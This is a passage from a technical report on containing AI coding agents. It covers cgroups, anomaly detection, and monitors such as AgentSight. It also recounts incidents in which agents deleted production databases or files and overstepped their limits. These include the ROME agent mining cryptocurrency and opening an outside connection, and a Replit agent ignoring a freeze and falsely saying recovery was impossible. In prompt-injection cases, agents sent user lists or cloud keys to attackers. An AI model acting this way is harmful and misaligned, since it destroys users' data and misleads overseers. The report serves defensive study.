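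2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor the same file, so that every check would change it. Ash started two background scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were endless loops. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and difficulty stopping the scripts among the problems. It left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.
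3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. The exchange ended without intervention after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Along the way, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

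The fourth attempt averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. Its total was less than a thirtieth of the engineering benchmark's cap of 2,000,000 tokens for a single run, so a token limit might never have stopped it. The agents were also following their instruction, which included no stopping point.

The second attempt is the better example of a leak, although even there the request didn't say when to stop monitoring. Ash could have asked, but instead a short chat request from someone other than the owner led to two permanent processes on the owner's server.

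Shapira and colleagues describe one run of each attempt, with two agents that used the same model, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. They write that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, which is hard to reconcile with the first one ending after about three minutes. They don't report how much processor time or memory the two scripts used.

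### Control groups

Linux can limit and stop a set of processes together by placing them in a control group, or cgroup. A harness could create one for each tool call and set limits like these:

```
pids.max      200              processes and threads
memory.high   1500M            slow the group down above this
memory.max    2G               kill if memory stays at this limit
cpu.max       200000 100000    two processors' worth of time
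```

When the group reaches `pids.max`, the kernel blocks new processes but does not stop existing ones. This limits a program that keeps starting copies of itself, which could otherwise make the machine unusable before it ran out of memory.

When a group's memory use exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory from them, but doesn't kill any. If the group reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group. Another setting makes it kill the whole group instead, so that part of a job doesn't keep running without the rest.

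The `cpu.max` setting here limits the group to 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time, or two processors running constantly. All four limits are off by default.

The kernel can also kill a group or freeze it, which stops its processes until someone unfreezes them. Heo notes that killing a group correctly handles processes being created at that moment. A harness that kills processes one at a time could miss a child that starts just after the harness reads the list of processes.

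Control groups are good at catching leaks because a new process always starts in its parent's group. It stays there even if init becomes its new parent or it starts a new session, and an ordinary process can't leave without write access to certain control files above its group. When a command ends, the harness can read a file that shows whether the group still contains a live process. If one remains and nobody asked for a background service, the process has leaked, and the harness can kill the whole group.

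Containers make leaked processes simpler to clean up. *Planarian* (2026) describes harnesses that create a container for a task and remove it when the task ends, which also ends the processes inside. But leaks can build up during a long task, and removing the container would end any server the user wanted to keep. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that can release a sandbox between two commands to save memory, but only if the last command and all its descendants have ended. It keeps the sandbox if the task needs a background server.

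### What control groups miss

A control group covers only the processes inside it. The table shows what happens to several kinds of leftovers when the harness puts the agent's commands in one group.

| What the agent leaves behind | What the control group can do |
|---|---|
| A test worker whose parent has ended | Limit it or kill it |
| A program that keeps starting copies of itself | Cap the number of copies |
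| An endless script that mostly waits | Kill it, though it may never reach a limit |
| A job in the system's scheduler | Nothing, because the scheduler starts the job in another group |
| A container started through Docker | Usually nothing, because Docker puts it in another group |
| Unused files and disk images | Nothing |

The limits apply to how much a group uses at any one time, not to its total use. A leaked process restricted to half a processor could still use 108 hours of processor time in nine days. The harness therefore has to end the group when the task is over, even if the group has never reached a limit.

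Scheduled jobs are harder to stop because there may be no process to kill. The agent adds an entry to a list, and the scheduler starts a new process at the given time, even if the harness has already killed the agent's process group. A harness could deny the agent access to the system's scheduler or give every job an end date. Claude Code's scheduler takes the second approach. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Esc or Ctrl+C doesn't stop a task that repeats at a fixed interval, but the task expires after seven days.

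A larger boundary, such as a virtual machine, can also help. Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own virtual machine, so deleting Flux's would have removed both the scheduled job and any scheduler running there. It wouldn't have stopped Ash, which ran on another machine.

Control groups can limit how fast processes read from and write to a disk, but not how much they store on it. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that disk use in current agent systems grew steadily with the number of finished tasks, because the systems didn't delete the tasks' container images. The disk would eventually fill up even though every process had ended.

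### Why one memory limit is a poor fit

Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup after measuring how much memory and processor time coding agents use. They ran Claude Code 144 times, on 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The repeated test commands that can cause false loop alarms also take up time. Zheng and colleagues found three or more in a row in 108 of the 111 GLM runs and 28 of the 33 Haiku runs, and the longest series had 56 retries. Retries took up 20.5% of execution time with GLM and 7.4% with Haiku.

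Memory also built up during retries, with 502 MB left unreleased in the worst case. Leaked test processes are one possible explanation, but the study doesn't report which processes held the memory or whether any survived their tool calls. Some of the 502 MB may also have been cached file contents, which Linux counts towards a group's memory but can reclaim when another program needs the space.

Memory use was very uneven. The harness needed about 185 MB throughout, while test runs and package installations often raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. The most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB before falling back to about 230 MB within seconds.

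A fixed memory limit for this task can be too high or too low. If the operator reserves 4,060 MB, more than 90% of it is idle on average, and a machine with 128 GB has room for only about 32 such agents. If the operator sets the limit at 300 MB, slightly above the average, the kernel kills a process during the first large test. That process could be the harness, and the agent would then lose the conversation it had in memory. Starting again is slow and may lead to a different result. In three runs of one task, the agent took between 222 and 402 seconds and produced three different solutions.

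Setting a limit doesn't reserve any memory, which makes the first problem less serious. Heo points out that the limits of all the groups on a machine can add up to more memory than the machine has. An operator could allow every agent 4,060 MB and rely on their peaks rarely coinciding, though several large tests at once could then exhaust the machine's memory. Memory is wasted only if the operator wants to guarantee that every agent can reach its peak at any time.

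### A limit for each command

AgentCgroup gives each agent a control group and creates a smaller group inside it for every shell command. A small program replaces the usual shell and sets this up, so the harness doesn't need changing. The agent can declare how much memory a command is likely to need, such as "high" for a test suite or "low" for reading a file, and AgentCgroup sets the command's `memory.high` accordingly.

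When memory runs short, eBPF programs in the kernel slow low-priority commands and, if necessary, freeze them. If a command still fails, AgentCgroup adds a message to its output with details such as peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent could then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

This design could also help find leaked processes. AgentCgroup removes a command's group when the command exits, but Linux won't remove a group that contains a live process. A failed removal would show that the command had left a process running. Zheng and colleagues don't say what AgentCgroup does in that case.

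The preliminary test replayed recorded memory use from one high-priority and two low-priority agent sessions at 50 times the original speed. Together the sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority sessions. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the delay in the high-priority session's slowest 5% of memory requests from about 71 to 50 milliseconds.

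These results support slowing a process down instead of killing it, but they come from only three recordings. No live agent took part, so the test couldn't measure whether agents estimate their needs well or respond sensibly to the messages. The prototype also needs changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review, so most users can't simply install it.

AgentCgroup fared less well in a later comparison. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to a crowded server and replayed recorded agent sessions with real tool calls. Depending on the workload, 52–84% of the tool calls ran at close to their normal speed. That was 9–42% below the share for the researchers' own system, and similar to the result of accepting new sandboxes until the server was full. However, the adapted version applied limits to the whole sandbox because it couldn't create a separate group for each tool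 call, so the comparison leaves out a central part of AgentCgroup's design.

It does identify a drawback of slowing commands down. If an agent is trying to make a program faster, a delay caused by other agents can make a good change look bad. The researchers' system mostly avoids this by holding back a demanding tool call until the server has enough capacity to run it at normal speed.

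## Detecting unusual behaviour

A leaked script that uses little memory or processor time may never reach a limit. An agent can also do harm with one short command, such as sending a password file to a stranger. If no rule blocks the action, the only clue may be that the agent has never done anything like it before.

Anomaly detection compares what a program does with a record of its normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. A rule against deleting the customer database needs no such record because its author has named the harmful act, but the rule can't catch harm that its author didn't foresee. An anomaly detector might catch such harm, but it can report only that the behaviour is unusual.

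Unusual behaviour is often harmless. If an agent that has only worked on Python projects gets a task in Rust, it will run a compiler it has never used and download packages from a new address. Harmful behaviour can also be ordinary. An agent that deletes a `build` folder every day may one day delete a `build` folder that contains the only copy of someone's results, and the system calls will be the same as the day before.

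### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs by the order of their system calls. They stored which calls followed which within a short distance in normal runs, then counted the combinations in a new run that were not in the profile. They ignored the calls' arguments, so the profiles contained no file names or addresses.

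As a toy example, suppose a program reads a settings file and then writes a report. Its normal run looks like this:

```
open, read, close, open, write, close
```

For each call, the detector records which calls come one and two places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `write` | `close` |
| `read` | `close` | `open` |
| `close` | `open` | `write` |
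| `write` | `close` | – |

One day the program connects to a server instead of opening the report:

```
open, read, close, connect, write, close
```

A run of L calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs to check if the detector looks k places ahead, so this run, with L = 6 and k = 2, has 2 × (6 − 1.5) = 9. Four of the nine are missing from the table: `read` with `connect` two places later, `close` followed by `connect`, `connect` followed by `write`, and `connect` with `close` two places later. The run therefore scores 4/9, or 44%.

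If the program writes its report over the customer database, it makes the same calls in the same order as in a normal run, so the score is zero.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the profile needed only about 1,500 entries, and new ones almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls.

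They then recorded seven successful attacks, six on `sendmail` and one on a printing program. Between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs in these runs were unfamiliar. A mail-forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending a message to each other, scored 1.8%. Such a loop isn't malicious, but it can slow the machines down. Three of the attacks scored lower than the loop, so no single threshold would catch every attack and ignore the loop.

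Normal messages scored zero, but the researchers had kept adding unfamiliar patterns to the profile until none were left. They hadn't yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use, which would be a much better test for false alarms.

The method relies on a program's code staying the same, so that its system calls come from fixed places. An attack that makes the program run other code, or enter an unusual error state, tends to produce new sequences of calls. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss attacks that use only normal calls, and intruders who use someone else's account. The second gap matters for agents because they often work under a programmer's account.

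### Rare mistakes, many calls

In Joos and Pradel's test of AgentBouncer, an average task without an attack required 28,167 decisions about system calls and network requests. If an anomaly detector checked each of these and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the user would get about 2.8 false alarms per task, or about 56 a day at 20 tasks a day.

How many alarms are real depends on how rare harm is. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the attack takes ten harmful calls, and the detector catches all ten. Over 1,000 tasks, the totals are:

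| | Calls | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 28,167,000 | about 2,817 |

Only about one alarm in 283 is real. Most people would guess a much higher share, because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how few of the calls are harmful. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the correct share:

P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) / [P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm)]

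*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the formula to a small computer network. The example assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches 70% of the harmful records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson doubted that detectors could get their false-alarm rate low enough and expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms.

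A detector can check fewer events or give each task a single score. A single score limits false alarms to one per task, but the base-rate problem remains. If one task in 1,000 is harmful and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it still raises about ten false alarms for every harmful task. A score for the whole task may also arrive after the damage is done.

Some detectors for agents have false alarm rates far above 1%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions an earlier one that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on who has to deal with it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unauthorised agents on company computers, points out that an analyst loses a few minutes, whereas a notice on a user's screen interrupts someone who did nothing wrong.

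### Agents have no fixed routine

`sendmail` handles each message in much the same way, but an agent may solve the same task differently each time. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each of two versions of the code. Among ten runs of the same task on the same version, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. For one task, the range was 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Token counts are only indirect evidence of system calls, but an agent that reads seven times as much text has probably also opened more files and run more commands.

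*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) found that runs of the same task diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Memory use is also erratic. Ordinary tests can cause large bursts, so a sudden jump is not a reliable sign of a problem.

Agents also write new programs. A profile of `git` remains useful because the program stays the same from day to day, but a script that the agent wrote a minute ago has no past runs to build a profile from. A detector that treated every unfamiliar script as suspicious would flag much of a programming agent's normal work.

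King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected system-call records from 4,047 agent sessions for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Some sessions included attacks such as tampered tools or planted instructions. Even on the kernel measurements that best separated harmless sessions from malicious ones, the two groups had the same median and differed only at the extremes.

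King and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The default rules of Falco, an open-source tool that looks for suspicious system calls, scored about 0.57. Detectors trained on labelled sessions did better, and the best, using only kernel records, scored 0.92 on kinds of attack absent from its training. These detectors learned from attacks as well as normal behaviour, so they aren't pure anomaly detectors. The score also doesn't reflect how rare attacks are, so even at 0.92 most alarms could be false.

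Kernel records were very useful for detecting some attacks, such as one that quietly copied credentials into a log. They were less useful against an attack that only manipulated the text an agent retrieved, because it produced no distinctive system calls. King and colleagues compared ten detectors with Falco. Seven of the ten performed best on unfamiliar kinds of attack when they combined kernel records with the agent's messages and tool descriptions.

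Changing the agent's software can also mislead a detector. One of the trained detectors scored only 0.66 on sessions from a different agent. King and colleagues traced the failure to a count of files in the temporary folder. Claude Code, which produced the training sessions, always wrote files there, but the other agent often didn't. A routine software update could presumably cause a similar problem.

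Behaviour alone sometimes can't distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script through the same shell and made connections in the same pattern. The two differed only in which remote service they contacted, so a detector that ignores the service has to flag both or neither.

### AgentSight

*AgentSight* describes a way to supply some of the missing context. Instead of comparing a run with earlier runs, the tool compares the agent's actions with the messages between the agent and its model:

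1. An eBPF program copies the messages before the agent's software encrypts them, and the replies after it decrypts them.
2. Other eBPF programs record when the agent's process tree starts programs, opens files or connects to servers. A filter in the kernel drops events from other processes.
3. AgentSight links each reply from the model to the events that followed. It uses the process tree, the timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both records.
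4. A second language model examines the combined record, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

In tests with Claude Code, AgentSight added 0.4% to the time needed to compile a project, 3.4% to explore one and 4.9% to write code, an average of 2.9%. These figures come from three runs with AgentSight and three without. The difference for writing code was about one second, and identical agent runs vary so much that it could easily be due to chance.

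The researchers also present three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a project whose README file led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent obeyed it and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. The analysis explained the attack well but didn't prevent it, because the agent had already sent the list.

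The second case was a costly reasoning loop in which a research agent repeatedly called a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments and received an error each time. AgentSight's monitors detected the unusual use of resources and passed the record to the second model, which identified the tool error as the cause. The researchers don't report how many calls the agent made or what they cost. A simple repetition threshold would probably have caught this loop too, since the calls were identical, but it wouldn't have explained the cause.

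In the third case, six agents worked on the same software project, and AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging. The record showed that agents sometimes had to wait and retry because others had locked the files they needed. Nothing harmful had happened, but the researchers concluded that clearer roles could save time and tokens.

All three cases are demonstrations of problems that AgentSight found. The researchers don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses an attack, so the base-rate calculation isn't possible for it.

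### Agent-Warden

AgentSight follows an agent's process tree, but an agent can also affect other programs through files. Suppose an agent's script writes a settings file, and another program on the same machine later reads it. That program isn't a descendant of the agent, so the process tree doesn't connect the two.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to record this kind of connection. It marks the agent's process, and the mark spreads to child processes and through files, much as ActPlane's labels do. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark too.

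In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and another process renamed it. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent then started a program that read the file. The mark survived the renaming because Agent-Warden attaches it to the file rather than its name. Agent-Warden's record connected the agent to the monitoring script, but a log from the agent's own software did not.

Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two Agent-Warden versions and two processor types, and all 120 runs produced the expected record. They had designed the task to create this chain of events, so the result shows that the record-keeping is reliable but doesn't show that it would help find an unknown attack. In a separate test with bursts of new processes and file changes, Agent-Warden slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

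A mark means only that the agent may have influenced something. A parent process receives its child's mark even if it ignores everything the child produced, so the record can contain false links. The record can also have gaps because Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections, io_uring requests or files that a program accesses directly through memory. Restarting the machine also erases the marks on files, and the kernel may discard them when memory runs short.

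Agent-Warden has no record of what the user asked for and, unlike ActPlane, can't block anything. It is mainly useful to an investigator who already has an alarm about some process and wants to know whether an agent was involved.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba faced this kind of investigation while training an experimental agent called ROME. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised alerts early one morning about a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

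The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a faulty network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

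The agent's makers responded by building training tasks with hidden safety risks, along with examples of how to complete them safely. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that they also tightened the agent's restrictions.

The cause remains unclear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning. Live Science suggests that material about mining in the agent's training data may have contributed. Live Science also describes the mining as a way to earn a higher reward, which is hard to reconcile with the makers' statement that the tasks didn't require it.

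The case became widely known in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) gives the impression that the alarms ended a single attempt, but the makers describe recurring violations.

ROME is good evidence for keeping a monitor outside the agent's software, because the first warning came from the firewall rather than the training measurements. From the alerts alone, the team suspected the wrong cause, and they needed the agent's logs to find the right one. The developers don't say how many incidents there were, how long the mining lasted or what it cost, so we can't tell from this case how common such behaviour is.

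The ROME incident is weaker evidence for anomaly detection. The firewall reported violations of existing security rules and a familiar pattern of traffic, and detecting these didn't require a record of how ROME normally behaved. If the agent had wasted the same processors on pointless calculations, the firewall would have reported nothing, because there would have been no suspicious traffic.

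## What local controls miss on production systems

A production system is a live system that real users or a business depend on, such as the database behind a shop's website. It usually runs on rented servers, and an agent reaches it over the network with a credential. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to contact the database and has a password that lets it delete customer records, it can delete them without breaking any local rule.

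### Two requests that look alike

Suppose an agent helps to run a website on Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. Railway's customers keep their data in volumes, which work like disks. Programs manage volumes by sending requests to a single web address. Simplified, a request to read a volume's name and a request to delete the volume could look like this:

```
query    { volume(id: "v1") { name } }
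mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "v1") }
```

A program makes the same system calls for two different requests to Railway. Each time, it connects to Railway's address, sends some data and reads the reply. Encryption hides the data from a check on system calls, so a rule that allows one request also allows the other.

If the agent writes a request on the `curl` command line, the kernel receives the full text as arguments when `curl` starts. A command rule or a language model could check the text then, before `curl` sends the request, unless the agent puts the request in a script.

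### What a proxy can read

A proxy that decrypts web traffic, such as AgentBouncer's, can distinguish the two requests because it can read the word `volumeDelete`. It could refuse all deletions or refer them to a human. Many databases use their own protocols instead of web requests, and the proxy would have to parse those too.

The proxy still lacks facts that only the service has. The request identifies the volume as `v1` but doesn't show whether that volume belongs to a test copy or the live system, what rights the credential carries, or what else the service will delete along with the volume. A proxy could ask the service before forwarding a request, but somebody would have to write that check for each service.

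Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a proxy that also holds the credential. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy adds it if the destination is on an approved list. The agent can't leak the credential because it never receives it. But it can still make any request the credential permits at an approved address, so the credential needs narrow permissions. In Docker's example, the cloud service sets those limits, not the proxy.

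### Five incidents

These cases show which permissions the agents used. They became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents damage live systems.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's production database. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume, which took nine seconds.

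Crane had created the token to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens did exist, including ones for a single environment, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that PocketOS had one with access to the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab therefore disagree about whether tokens could be limited by environment. Crane seems to be right that they couldn't be limited by operation, because Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token that can only change web addresses.

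In a later blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud. This is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and reproduce the same command, which goes to Railway's address.

The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

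Crane had thought the newer backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. But no customer could have counted on this. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, after another customer lost a volume, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

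Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action because the model generated it after the event.

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service on which an AI agent builds and runs apps. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business site SaaStr, told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the production database. The agent didn't need to find a key to the live data because Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, according to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*. SaaStr adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze on changes, so Lemkin's instruction worked only if the model followed it.

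The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Lemkin's post, reproduced by LatestLY, says that Replit's rollback worked.

SaaStr says the agent's false answer about recovery nearly prevented the data from being restored, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. After a deletion, users should therefore check the recovery options themselves. The Stack considers the incident minor because backups existed and Lemkin had simply believed the agent, which is a reasonable view of the final damage.

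#### Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage of one Amazon cloud system in parts of mainland China. Kiro had run into a problem and chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Kiro normally needs approval from two people, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

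Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. The company calls the report of a second outage entirely false. Its statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. According to Docker, rebuilding it took most of the 13 hours.

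#### A database migration, July 2026

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about one that went wrong. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that can check migrations by emptying a disposable "shadow" database and replaying them there. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of a shadow database's. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

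The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a user might well have put it on an allowlist. The developer recovered only part of the data from backups and other copies, and had to rebuild the site. The developer's post is the only source for this story.

#### 48,000 local files, September 2026

The last case happened on a developer's own computer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a since-deleted Reddit post in which the developer said Claude Code had removed 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to correct copies of the files and leave the originals alone.

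The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were only pointers to the real ones. While clearing the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, though only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé…*, traces the error to a clean-up script the agent had written. It used the developer's own permission to delete files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which still listed thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them.

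In this case the operating system had the information needed to block the deletions, because it received a request for each one and had to find the real file before removing it. A sandbox that allowed deletions only inside the test copy would probably have saved the originals, even though the agent had misunderstood the folders.

#### What interception would have received

The middle column of the table is an inference from the published accounts, since none of them includes a record of system calls.

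| Incident | What a local check would probably have received | What could have prevented or undone the damage |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The opening of a file with a token, the start of `curl` with the deletion in its arguments, and a connection to Railway | A token limited to web addresses, or a delay before deletion |
| Replit | A connection to the database the agent normally used | A separate database for development |
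| Kiro | An encrypted request to Amazon's cloud | A role without the right to delete the environment, or a second person's approval |
| July migration | The start of Prisma with the live database's address in its arguments, and a connection to that database | A separate test database, or an account that can't remove tables |
| September files | About 55,550 deletions, with the location of each file | A local rule limiting deletions to the test copy |

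In the PocketOS case, a rule against `volumeDelete` would have matched the command. But somebody would have had to think of adding that rule beforehand, and Crane didn't know the token could delete anything. A language model that reads commands might have flagged the command without such a rule.

### Data that leaves by a permitted route

An agent can leak credentials as well as use them for deletions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a prompt sent by email led Claude to send a colleague's Amazon cloud keys to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. A real attacker could have used those keys from another computer, where controls on the colleague's machine would have had no effect. Only Amazon's cloud could then have refused the requests, for example after someone had cancelled the keys.

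The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the discussion to show whether an agent had read it.

Claude Cowork, the agent that uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, can't work without contacting Anthropic's service. Anthropic now calls each approved address a "capability grant" because approving it permits every function behind it, in this case uploads to any account. Similarly, an agent that may contact Railway's address to read a volume's name can also send a request to delete the volume, and only the token's permissions can prevent the deletion.

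Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued for that session. It rejects an attacker's key even if the key is valid. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. A proxy can therefore have information about a request's origin that the service lacks.

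A similar rule might have saved PocketOS's database. A proxy that accepted only a token issued for the agent's task would have refused the one the agent found in an unrelated file. But this check doesn't restrict what the agent does with its own token.

### When a control stops a job halfway

Time limits, memory limits and monitors such as AgentSentinel kill processes that are already running. Killing a process usually keeps the damage from growing on a programmer's machine, but on a live system it can cause damage itself, because the process may have finished only part of a job.

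Suppose an agent runs a script that refunds 100 customers through a payment service, and a memory limit kills the script after 60 refunds. The harness reports that the command failed. If the agent reruns the script from the beginning, the first 60 customers may be refunded twice. Some payment services can prevent this by ignoring repeated requests with the same identifier, but only if the script supplies the identifiers.

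Databases have a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the process stops before it confirms the transaction, the database undoes the changes. It can't undo an email, a payment or the deletion of a server, and some databases can't undo changes to the structure of their tables. A long job may also consist of many transactions, and the database won't undo those already confirmed.

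Interrupting a "delete and recreate" plan can leave a system deleted but not recreated. If someone had killed Kiro after the deletion, the environment would presumably have stayed deleted. Similarly, if someone had killed Prisma just after it emptied the 22 tables, the website would have had no data and possibly no usable tables.

Killing the process can also come too late to cancel the request it sent. Once Railway had accepted the request to delete PocketOS's volume, killing `curl` would probably have stopped the reply from arriving but not the deletion.

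Freezing a process is gentler, but the frozen process may hold a lock on a customer's record that it has changed without committing the change. The website's own updates to that record may then have to wait while Argus waits for a decision. For live systems, it's therefore better to check a job before it starts. If a harness has to stop a job partway through, it should tell the operator which steps have finished, so that nobody repeats them by mistake.

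### Controls at the service

A production service receives the actual request and can determine what it will affect, so it can reject a deletion whether the request came from a shell command, came from a script or was made with a stolen key.

#### Credentials with fewer rights

The simplest control is to give the agent its own credential with only the rights its task needs. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can create an account that reads tables but can't change them:

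```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent;
```

Anthropic says that an agent with read-only access to a database can be used far more widely than one that writes to production. If the agent uses a read-only account, the database will refuse a command to delete the customer table. But the agent can still read every customer's details, so the restriction doesn't prevent a leak.

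Replit now has its agent read production data from a copy that the agent can't change. Not every service offers read-only access. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that a password for Prisma's own database service always gives read and write access to the whole database.

A narrow credential also helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it did the damage with a token unrelated to its task. Companies need to know which credentials exist. Until November 2026, only a workspace token's creator could see or cancel it on Railway. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announces that administrators can now see and cancel every workspace token. PocketOS's token covered a whole account, so administrators might still not have seen it.

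Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the agent a token for one session. Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting the user's own access, and an attacker who obtains a leaked token can use it only until Anthropic cancels it.

#### Protection against deletion

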